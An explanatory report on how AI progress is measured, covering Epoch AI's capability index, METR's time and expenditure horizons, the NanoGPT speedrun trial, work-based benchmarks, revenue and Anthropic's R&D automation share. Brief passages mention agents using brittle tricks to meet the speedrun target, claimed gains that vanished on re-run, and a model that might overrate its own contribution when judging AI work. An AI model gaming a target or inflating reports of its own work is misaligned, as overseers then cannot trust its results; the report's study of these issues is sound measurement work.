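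The linear trend has held up reasonably well so far. Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models gained 0.55 units a year on the original scale, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. Judging by GPT-4 and GPT-5, one of those units is worth about 23 ECI points. At that rate, a line drawn from GPT-5 would reach about 164 by September 2026. The top of the interval gives 167, which is what Astra scored. Epoch AI finds a linear rise of 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. It also counts the index among the three measures out of four that show a recent acceleration.

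Small differences in index scores are unreliable. Epoch AI's 90% interval is 145.3 to 148.5 for o3 and 142.6 to 147.3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These intervals overlap, so o3's 2.4-point lead could be noise. Its lead over o1 is more reliable, because o1's interval ends at 143.7, below the start of o3's.

Ho and colleagues used a makeshift method for their error bars. They moved one model's capability away from its best-fit value and recorded how far it could go before the fit became 5% worse. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) replaces this kind of calculation with a statistical model that assigns probability distributions to the unknown quantities. Barry says the change gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and makes it possible to compare models directly.

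### What a point on the index means

An ECI score of 150, unlike a time or a price, means nothing to people who have never seen a benchmark. Ho and colleagues suggest two ways to interpret the scores. One is to compare them with the gaps between familiar models, so that o1-mini is about half a "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump" better than GPT-4. They admit that people's impressions of these models are vague, and that a future system two jumps ahead would be hard to picture.

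Their other suggestion is to translate the index into time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. They fitted a line relating capability to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models that had both measurements and tested it on the rest. The result was

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

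This gives a horizon of about four minutes for GPT-4 and three hours for GPT-5. Each additional unit of capability multiplies the horizon by about 40, so steady gains on the index correspond to exponential growth in task length.

On the models held back for testing, the index explained 85% of the variation in log time horizons. The median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 62%, so the index seems more informative than a typical single benchmark. FrontierMath reached 97%, but on only around ten models, which is too few to make that figure reliable.

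Fithian's results suggest that a straight line is too simple to relate difficulty for AI systems to the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely changes between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30, but outside that range the relationship is almost linear. A model could therefore progress from two-minute to 30-minute tasks with little gain in capability, which a conversion with one constant rate would miss.

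### Related indices

The idea of inferring a common capability from many benchmarks is older than the ECI. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) looked for patterns across the benchmark scores of existing models, to predict performance without the expense of training a series of models at different sizes.

They used principal component analysis, which replaces many correlated measurements with a few combinations that capture most of the variation. As Fogelson and colleagues explain, they first converted the scores with the same formula that turns 88% into 2, and the main component then correlated with the logarithm of training compute. Ho and colleagues add that a few components accounted for much of the variation and, within certain model families, rose linearly with log compute.

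Unlike this work, the ECI uses an equation that assumes nothing about compute, so researchers can use the index to study how compute affects capability. The ECI also differs in having only one dimension. Ho and colleagues accept that one dimension does not accurately describe AI systems and say they chose it to see how well the simplest version would work. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, their model predicts too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high a score for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, which tests whether models can tell where a photograph was taken, several Claude models score lower than predicted and Gemini models score higher.

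Burnham's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) found that two components explained most of the variation in essentially the same data. The first roughly matches the single score, and the second separates models that are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics, a profile common among Anthropic's Claude models. Two models with the same ECI score can therefore be good at different things.

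Leaderboards such as LMArena ask people to choose between two models' answers, then use the votes to rate the models much as chess federations rate players. This also produces a single scale, but it requires a constant supply of human votes and doesn't estimate how difficult individual benchmarks are. The ECI uses only existing benchmark results, so it takes very little work to produce.

Developers and evaluators now keep indices too. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the non-profit evaluator METR used Anthropic's benchmark index to study the company's pace of development, but warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement. METR also models a measure called MCI in its update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which has separate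 appendices on the MCI's modelling method and on time-horizon diagnostics. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

### Sparse and uneven data

Ho and colleagues had about a fifth of the 6,802 possible scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. From these they had to estimate roughly 250 parameters, which leaves around five scores for each. Old and new models are rarely tested on the same benchmarks, so the estimated capability gap between them depends on a chain of comparisons, and an error in one comparison carries over to those that build on it.

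They dealt with this partly by excluding any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks, and changing this cutoff made little difference to their results. The equation also fits reasonably well where data are plentiful, explaining on average 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results and 81% on those with more than 40. This is good evidence that one number summarises results on the well-covered benchmarks, but it is little evidence about the newest ones, which have the fewest results.

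Epoch AI runs some of the tests itself under consistent conditions and takes the other scores from outside sources, where the instructions, software tools and computation given to each model can vary. If a model has several scores on one test, the index uses the highest.

Averaging over whole benchmarks causes a further problem. If someone splits a 200-question test into two 100-question tests of similar difficulty, the same questions count about twice as much in the fit. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend moving to question-level data as more becomes available. Until then, users who distrust the mixture can choose their own benchmarks or weight them differently, provided the benchmarks have enough models in common.

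### The choice of curve

The logistic curve determines how much capability each change in score represents. Ho and colleagues chose it because scores have to flatten out at both ends and benchmark results tend to follow an S-shape as compute grows or time passes, though many other curves are also S-shaped. They treat the logistic as a simple default and also try relaxing that assumption.

Fogelson and colleagues give a reason to expect a different curve relating capability to benchmark scores. If a model has to get every token of an answer right, and its error on each token falls as a power of training compute, then its accuracy follows a Gompertz curve in the logarithm of compute. This curve approaches the top more slowly than it leaves the bottom. If capability is linear in log compute, scores should follow the same kind of curve as capability increases.

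The table compares these two curves with the normal curve, another common choice in item response theory. For each curve, one unit is the gain that takes a model from 27% to 50%.

| Change in score | Logistic | Normal | Gompertz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27% to 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% to 88% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| 88% to 98% | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.9 |

The models from the earlier example, at 27% and 88%, are three units apart on the logistic curve and 3.7 on the Gompertz curve. The curves differ most near the top, where the last ten percentage points span twice as many units on one curve as on another.

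Overlapping tests provide a partial check on the curve. If it is wrong, two models will seem to be a different distance apart near the top of an easy test than in the middle of a harder one, and the fit will be worse. But this check works only if every benchmark has a curve of the same shape. In practice the shapes differ somewhat, because guessing and faulty questions give tests different floors and ceilings.

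### The supply of new tests

The index can remain useful after its individual tests saturate, but only if people keep writing harder ones. Epoch AI's collection favours benchmarks that are not yet saturated, and new benchmarks attract attention largely because they separate current models, so the set of tests changes along with the models. If the questions in newer tests cover a narrower range of difficulty, small gains in capability will produce large gains in score. The equation can account for this because each benchmark has its own slope, but that slope has to be estimated from whichever models happen to have taken both old and new tests. In the invented example, model Z could be anywhere from 3.5 to 5 because the slope was unknown.

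The newest tests are the hardest to rate for difficulty. Most models score close to zero on them, and in that range large differences in capability hardly affect the score. Ho and colleagues think their index probably overestimates the difficulty of these tests for this reason. This could inflate the index score of the first model to do well on one, until later results correct the estimate.

A similar problem appears at the top of the score range. In late 2025 Ho and colleagues found that the hardest benchmarks, such as FrontierMath Tier 4, were still well beyond the best models. Less than a year later, Astra saturated the corrected version of Tier 4. At that level, going from 39 to 40 correct answers out of 41 moves a model as far along the logistic curve as about seven more correct answers would near the middle of the range. A perfect 41 doesn't correspond to any finite capability, so if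 a model got full marks on every benchmark, only the penalty on extreme values would keep its index score finite.

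## The case for measuring tasks by the time people need

An ECI score has no natural zero and means little to people who don't know the benchmarks. METR, a non-profit evaluator, avoids both problems with time horizons, which rate AI agents by how long skilled people need for the tasks the agents can complete. (An agent is a language model with software that lets it run commands and work through a task in many steps.) If an agent succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour, its 50% time horizon is one hour.

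Working time is measured on a ratio scale, with a true zero and a fixed unit, and it has no upper limit because there can always be a longer task. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) wanted a measure that could put GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 on the same chart, since no single benchmark can usefully compare models that far apart in ability.

The available tasks limit what this metric can measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with TH1.1, the enlarged version of the original task suite. If an AI system could succeed at least half the time on every task human experts can do, its 50% horizon would be infinite.

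The horizon describes the difficulty of the task, though people often take it to be the length of time an AI system can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Short tasks also don't add up to a long one. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could divide the problems among themselves. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only in light of the earlier ones.

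### The original study

Kwa and colleagues, who work at METR, first released their results in March 2025. They used 170 tasks, almost all from three sets.

| Set | Tasks | Human time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Make a model-training script run faster |

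METR wrote the short SWAA tasks for this study because early models such as GPT-2 could not do longer ones. For the other two sets, it hired professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. They worked in the same computer environment as the AI agents while METR recorded their screens. On HCAST, they earned bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. METR's own employees did the SWAA tasks in a web app that timed only how long they took to read and answer each question, because the usual setup added several seconds or more.

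Together these people made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours. Kwa and colleagues rated each task by the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5. They chose the geometric mean because the times were spread roughly evenly in ratios and because it predicted AI performance better. They had to estimate the time themselves for 21 HCAST tasks. In RE-Bench, everyone had eight hours to get the best result they could, so the human time was set in advance, and the pass mark was the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

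Each agent then attempted each task about eight times. Kwa and colleagues counted every attempt as a success or a failure and fitted the equation

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

where σ is the logistic curve, t is the human time for the task, and h and β are estimated separately for each agent. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so h is the agent's 50% horizon. The slope β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.

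This is close to the equation behind the ECI, with log h in place of capability and log t in place of difficulty. But Epoch AI estimates difficulty from AI models' benchmark scores, so results for one model can affect the ECI of others. Kwa and colleagues fix the difficulty beforehand by timing people, so they can calculate each agent's horizon separately.

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length, about the average on METR's tasks. A 30-minute task is one doubling shorter than the horizon, so the chance of success is σ(0.6), or about 65%. A two-hour task is one doubling longer, so the chance is σ(−0.6), or about 35%. For an 80% chance, the expression inside σ has to equal ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. The task must then be 1.39/0.6 = 2.3 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon, so the agent's 80% horizon is 60/2^2.3, or about 12 minutes.

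The measured 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date and estimated a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 days.

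The trend is more certain than any single model's horizon. If the suite happens to contain unusually easy one-hour tasks, it will overstate the horizon of every model that can attempt them, but this will raise the trend line much more than it changes the slope. In a January 2026 note on the method's limitations, METR gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of four hours and 49 minutes, with an interval from under two hours to over 20. The researcher who wrote the note helped lead the original study and admits to having no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 hours or 6.5.

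### A half-life for AI agents

An AI agent may be able to do an eight-hour task but not a 16-hour one, even if the longer task is just two eight-hour tasks in a row. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested a simple explanation, which is that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of the time a person would need for the task. If so, an agent with a 50% chance of completing one eight-hour task has only a 25% chance of completing two in a row.

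The 50% horizon is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive material, and the chance of completing a task of length t is

P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

If an agent's chance of completing a task of length t is 0.5^(t/h), where h is its 50% horizon, then setting that chance to 0.8 gives t = h × ln 0.8/ln 0.5, or 0.322h. The 80% horizon should therefore be about a third of the 50% horizon for every agent. As a rough check, three stretches with an 80% chance each give 0.8³ = 0.51, which is close to 50%.

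A constant failure rate would make sense if long tasks consist of many steps that must all succeed and agents rarely recover from mistakes. Ord found that the resulting exponential curve fitted METR's data about as well as the logistic curve, with one adjustable number per agent instead of two. If the failure rate is constant, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be 0.32 times the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, these lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

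Claude Opus 4.5 fits a constant failure rate much worse. On the original suite its 50% horizon was 289 minutes, which would imply an 80% horizon of 93 minutes if the failure rate were constant. Its measured 80% horizon was 27 minutes, or 0.09 times the 50% horizon.

By February 2026 Ord had given up the constant rate, mainly because of another researcher's analysis of METR's data. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, explains that the new analysis let the failure rate change during a task, using the curve

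P(success) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

A k of 1 gives a constant failure rate, and a k below 1 means the rate falls as the task goes on. The estimates were around 0.6 for most AI models and 0.37 for people. With a k of 0.6, the failure rate drops by about a quarter whenever the time spent on the task doubles.

Even this doesn't fully account for Opus 4.5, since a k of 0.6 predicts an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes. Ord found the gap puzzling and thought noise might be responsible. METR's January note describes another possible cause. The fitted curve has only two adjustable numbers, so its two ends can't move independently. An agent that improves on very long tasks can therefore get a flatter curve and a lower 80% horizon without getting worse at short tasks.

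The table shows how much depends on the choice of curve for an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour.

| | Constant rate | Falling rate (k = 0.6) | METR's curve (β = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a 2-hour task | 25% | 35% | 35% |
| Success on an 8-hour task | 0.4% | 9% | 14% |
| 80% horizon | 19 minutes | 9 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 52 seconds | 3 seconds | 18 seconds |

The two-parameter curves are hard to tell apart near the middle, where most of the data are, but they give different estimates for very reliable performance. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, which it estimates would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths, almost all free of faults. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

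It is also unclear whether agents fail less often as they get further into a task. Tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty, and averaging over them can produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of its tasks and two hours on the other half. Its average success rate is 48% on one-hour tasks and 13% on four-hour tasks. A single constant failure rate that gave 48% success at one hour would give only 5% at four, so the failure rate seems to fall even though it is constant on every task. Ord raised this possibility in the 2025 paper.

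Repeated attempts at the same task can help show whether an agent's failure rate changes during the task. If the rate is constant, the agent is exactly as likely to succeed twice in a row at a one-hour version as once at a two-hour version. This also holds for a mixture of easy and hard tasks if the mixture is the same at every length. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, applied this test to METR's data. For the five models with the longest horizons in the original release, two attempts both succeeded about as often as one attempt at a task only 1.3 times as long (the median across models). This suggests that the failure rate rises during a task.

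But Zhao's result depends on assumptions that the data can't verify, such as that repeated attempts are independent. It also disappeared in the TH1.1 data when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. AI assistants did much of the mathematics in this single-author preprint, so it needs an independent check. Zhao also points out that difficulty may grow faster than human time, in which case the failure rate within a task need not change. To settle the question, researchers would have to test agents on the same task at several lengths.

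Among tasks of a given length, agents tend to succeed consistently on some and fail consistently on others. METR found that GPT-5, with a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon therefore reflects which tasks an agent can do more than how consistently it does them.

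### Other kinds of task

The original suite consisted mostly of software and research tasks. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the method to nine existing benchmarks. It used only benchmarks with published AI scores and some information about how long people take to complete the tasks.

METR could estimate the horizon and the slope together if a benchmark reported results for individual tasks or for easy and hard subsets. For benchmarks with only an overall score, it assumed a slope of 0.6 and calculated the horizon that would produce that score. This assumption can distort growth rates. On LiveCodeBench, a competitive programming test, the real slope is much steeper than 0.6, and assuming 0.6 made progress look faster than it did in the detailed results.

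| Domain | 50% horizon | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, competition mathematics and programming | About 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its visual interface | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar, but about two years behind |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Measured by a separate method | Doubling about every 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | – |

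The similar growth in software, science and mathematics is some evidence that the original trend was not peculiar to METR's own tasks. METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential. But the human times were often rough. For one set of mathematics problems, METR estimated how contestants would divide up a three-hour exam, and for a computer-use benchmark it used the lengths of recorded demonstrations. It also warns that people may tend to build benchmarks in areas where they expect progress soon, which would leave out the slowest domains. The study did not cover management or nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

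Absolute time horizons differ so much between kinds of task that no single figure describes a model. In a January note, METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at only about two minutes.

On some benchmarks the method didn't work, because longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly about videos under two minutes long and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating from these results would give it a horizon of over 1,000 minutes of video. METR rejected this figure and kept only benchmarks where, for at least half of the models, the odds of failure rose by a factor of at least 1.28 with each doubling of length. A slope of 0.6 corresponds to a factor of 1.8.

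A video's length is a poor measure of how long a person needs to answer questions about it, since they can skip through to find the answer. The results from SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, are harder to dismiss. The price of a job should roughly reflect the hours it takes, but it had no significant relationship with whether OpenAI's o1 succeeded, and METR still doesn't know why.

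Time horizons can also become unreliable when a benchmark saturates. On GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, the best models did nearly as well on questions that take people a long time as on quicker ones, so METR could not estimate their horizons reliably.

### Whom to time

Time is a well-defined unit, but the time a task takes depends on the person doing it. METR showed this in a small experiment on its own software. It gave outside contractors real problems that its staff had needed to fix. On the four problems it could compare, the contractors took roughly five to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. One problem required adding simple comments to ten files. A maintainer took five minutes and a contractor took 93, while AI agents did not solve it in about 30 attempts.

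AI agents' success rate on these problems was consistent with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times would predict. METR therefore recommends reading a two-hour horizon as two hours of work for a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project. If these few cases are typical, an agent with a one-hour horizon by contractors' times might have a horizon of only 3 to 12 minutes by maintainers' times.

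The timings also come from few people. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian report that METR typically had about four attempts per task. In TH1.1, 29% of the tasks have no usable measurement and rely on an expert's estimate instead. The people timed were also a narrow sample of the profession. METR's own employees timed the shortest tasks, and most of the contractors had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR accepts that the best engineers, such as those at leading AI companies, would have been faster still.

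Nearly half of the human attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench failed, and Kwa and colleagues left these out when rating task length. This probably makes the hardest tasks look too short. If three people finish in one, two and four hours and a fourth is still stuck after eight, the rating is two hours. METR counters that people often failed for reasons that don't apply to AI, such as boredom or a lack of the right expertise. The payment scheme also encouraged contractors to give up early and move on to tasks where they could expect to earn more.

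For short tasks, the recorded times are more likely to overstate how long the work itself takes. METR reviewed recordings of 50 attempts and found that, on tasks of five to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This may partly explain why Nguyen and Fithian found little difference in difficulty for AI between two-minute and 30-minute tasks.

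In its January note, METR accepts most of these points. It says that different conventions for human times could change a horizon by more than 1.25-fold, and that using the ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would alone raise the times by about 25%. But it argues that the growth rate was always the more important result and is much harder to change. If every human time were five times too long, every horizon would be too, and the doubling time would stay the same. With a doubling time of 207 days, the whole curve would shift by about 16 months. Random errors mostly cancel out, and METR found that adding more of them made little difference.

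This defence works only if the errors don't vary with the length of the task. Kwa and colleagues found that the errors did vary when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. Its human times were estimates for an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. Compared with the times of METR's contractors, these estimates were too short, especially for the easiest tasks. That made the weaker models' horizons too short and the growth too steep. The doubling time was about 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024.

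METR replies that even errors of this kind would have little effect on the long-run trend, because its longest tasks are about 10,000 times as long as its shortest. A simple calculation supports this. From GPT-2 to o3, the horizon grew about 3,300-fold, or 11.7 doublings. If METR had overestimated the length of the longest tasks by a factor of two, and o3's horizon were therefore twice its true value, the true growth would be 10.7 doublings, and the doubling time would be only about 9% longer.

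But the same error would matter much more over a short period. If a model's horizon appeared to be four times that of a model from a year earlier, but the later figure were twice the true value, the horizon would really have only doubled, and the doubling time would be 12 months instead of six. According to METR's note, Tom Cunningham, a colleague of its author, pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no measured human times, so METR could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

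## The case for measuring money and output

A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can finish, but not what the attempt cost or what the result was worth. Some researchers would rather measure these directly, by what AI earns, saves or produces. Dollars are a familiar unit with a true zero and no maximum, whereas Stanford HAI finds that tests meant to stay difficult for years now saturate within months.

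### The expenditure horizon

METR (2026) proposed the expenditure horizon in July for problems where a result can always get a little better, such as making a program run faster. It was meant to help measure how far AI can speed up its own development. METR saw two gaps in its time-horizon method for this purpose. The method scores each attempt as a pass or a fail, which discards information about how good the result was. It also doesn't fully specify how much an agent may spend, which matters if the agent is still improving its result when it has cost as much as a person would.

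The new measure, an agent's expenditure horizon, is the budget above which people get better results than the agent for the same money. To find it, researchers give the agent a problem and record its best result as its spending rises, counting both the fees for running the model and the cost of computing for its experiments. They then compare this curve with one for people, and the horizon is the budget at which the two cross. The curves cross because agents have tended to do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones.

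Suppose people can speed up a program by 1% for every $2,500 they spend, and an agent that spends x dollars speeds it up by 0.04√x percent.

| Budget | Speed-up by the agent | Speed-up by people |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| $2,500 | 2% | 1% |
| $10,000 | 4% | 4% |
| $40,000 | 8% | 16% |

The agent's horizon is $10,000, but a sensible buyer would stop using it after spending $2,500, because each further dollar would buy less improvement from the agent than from a person. By that point the agent has achieved a 2% speed-up that would have cost $5,000 in human labour, a saving of $2,500. METR considers this saving a somewhat better guide to an agent's economic value than the horizon, but finds the horizon easier to explain and estimate.

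In METR's apple-picking model, the buyer could not run the agent four times on $2,500 and get 2% each time. An agent can reach only some kinds of improvement, like the apples on the lower branches, and the first run takes most of them. An agent's horizon will therefore be shorter on a problem that other agents have already worked on.

The method also assumes that the curves cross. If an agent stayed ahead of people at every budget, it would have no expenditure horizon, and METR would instead report the agent's cost per 1% of improvement. So although dollars have no upper limit, the expenditure horizon would stop working as a measure at about the point where AI could take over the research.

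### The NanoGPT trial

METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight specified chips. In an April note, METR (2026) had recommended such contests for comparing agents' contributions with human progress over time. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

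To estimate the cost of human labour, METR interviewed two prolific contributors. They recalled spending 142 hours on six records that together brought a 9.8% improvement, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind every record from the code and the discussion around it. For the six records, these estimates were about 37% below the contributors' figures, so METR scaled all the estimates up and settled on about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

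This figure is probably too low. One contributor spent roughly another 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas. That is about 28 hours for each of that person's 18 records, more than the 24-hour average for the records in the interviews. The figure also leaves out the research behind any published ideas that contributors borrowed. Borrowing greatly affects the price. Each 1% cost only about $200 in the first 18 records, when people mostly adapted known techniques.

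Six models then worked alone on the contest, starting from a record of 85.56 seconds set in March 2026. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR re-ran their programs. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest and made training about 1.5% faster, while GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300 and a gain of about 1%. METR estimates that people had put $250,000 of labour into the contest, so even $3,300 is small by comparison. METR concludes that agents working alone have so far had a minimal effect on the contest's progress.

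The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the agents' ideas good enough to accept, but these accounted for only 50% to 60% of the speed-up. Most were small adjustments to settings. Some of the rest were brittle tricks, such as freezing part of the model once its loss was within 0.001 of the target.

Because the cost of human labour is very uncertain, METR recalculated the horizons with other values for it. Dividing each horizon by the assumed cost of 1% gives the speed-up at which the agent matches people.

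| Assumed human cost of 1% | Opus 4.8: horizon | Opus 4.8: speed-up | GPT-5.5: horizon | GPT-5.5: speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.3% | $2,300 | 0.9% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.4% | $9,400 | 0.9% |

METR argues that the speed-up should depend less on the human estimate than the horizon does. This is true between the second row and the third, where the horizons roughly quadruple and the speed-ups barely change. It fails between the first row and the second, and the two models also switch order. The $14,400 figure is more than the budget for a run, so it must be partly extrapolated. We therefore learn little from a single horizon in dollars unless we also know the assumed price of human work.

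At $150 an hour, $3,300 would pay for 22 hours of work, a figure we could try to compare with a time horizon. METR calls this conversion awkward because experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. It attributes that high share partly to its own software, which gave the agents constant access to 32 chips and probably encouraged waste. But it doubts that cheaper experiments would change the horizons much, since the agents' gains had mostly levelled off.

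Other problems could push the results either way. The starting program already contained some improvements by AI, which should shorten the horizons. The developers may have trained their models on the contest, which would distort the comparison. METR set aside earlier runs from a 2024 record because the models appeared to have memorized what later contestants had done. When METR asked the models about records set after the March 2026 one, their answers showed no knowledge of those records.

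The trial is also already out of date, since it did not include Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out. It covered only agents working alone, while most researchers use AI as an assistant. METR expects that people who choose well when to use an agent will outperform both people and agents working alone, but notes that some assisted workers have done worse than unassisted ones.

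### Tests built from paid work

The speedrun is one unusual problem. Other researchers have tried to cover more of the economy by building tests from paid work.

OpenAI introduced GDPval in September 2025. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, in 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. Other professionals in the same occupation compare a model's result with a person's, without knowing which is which. In the first results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

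A month after GDPval, Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety released the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and game development. On average, the projects had taken people about 29 hours and cost about $630. Evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work in place of the original. The best agent at launch, Manus, met that standard on 2.5% of projects.

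Scores of 47.6% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, within about a month of each other, show how much the result depends on the choice of work and the pass mark. GDPval gives the model a self-contained task with the files it needs, while the Remote Labor Index asks for a whole project that a client would pay for. Someone who saw only one of these scores could conclude that AI was close to matching professionals or that it could do almost none of their work.

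Neither score is in dollars, and both stop at 100%. Researchers could instead add up the fees for the projects that an agent completes, so that a $2,000 job counts for more than a $50 one. But the total would still be limited to about $150,000 for 240 projects. Fees are also an unreliable guide to difficulty, as the SWE-Lancer results suggest.

### Revenue as a yardstick

Revenue has no such limit, and it reflects what customers pay for. AI companies usually report it as a run rate, which is the revenue of a recent month multiplied by 12. For a fast-growing company, this can be far more than it took in over the past year. If monthly revenue grows smoothly tenfold over a year, the run rate at the end is about 2.3 times the revenue of the past 12 months.

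Companies also decide what to include. In June 2025 OpenAI told reporters that its annual recurring revenue had reached $10 billion, excluding licensing income from Microsoft and large one-off deals. In February 2026 Anthropic put its run rate at $14 billion and said that this had grown more than tenfold in each of the past three years. Both figures are old for companies growing this quickly. The companies also published them without audited accounts, and Anthropic's appeared in a funding announcement. Press reports based on unnamed sources are even weaker evidence, because readers can't check which definition the source used.

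Forecasters at the AI Futures Project reported in August 2026 that revenue had risen about tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. The best models have gained about 14 points a year, so at that rate revenue would grow about 8.6-fold a year (10^(14/15)). Linear progress on the index would then correspond to exponential growth in revenue.

If this relation held reliably, it would give an ECI point a practical meaning it otherwise lacks. But any two series that rise steadily over the same years will fit a formula of this kind, whether or not one causes the other. The evidence would be more persuasive if revenue growth slowed whenever the index stalled, or if companies whose models gained more points also gained more revenue.

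### How much of its own research AI leads

Research on the next model is one of the most important kinds of output for a company that builds AI. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes tracking how much of that research AI performs. Its R&D Automation Index uses Epoch AI's six-level scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI at AL3 can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says that Claude "leads", it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

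Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and no area that Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

Anthropic used its own models to rate the work from internal records, including Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that having AI judge AI-generated work is risky and that there is no standard method for making different companies' figures comparable. A model that overrates its own contribution would inflate Claude's share. If a newer model also rated more generously than the last one, some of the increase would come from the change in rating.

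Surveying employees instead may not be much better. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey about model use provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and question framing.

Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic, responding to criticism that it evaluates itself, plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to its employees'. This would help, though readers may still have to trust the evaluators' conclusions without seeing the evidence. For example, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

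Even an accurate share would be a poor long-run measure because it can't exceed 100%, and two more doublings from 26% would pass that limit. A share can also jump when ability improves only a little, if many tasks sit just below the line between AL3 and AL4.

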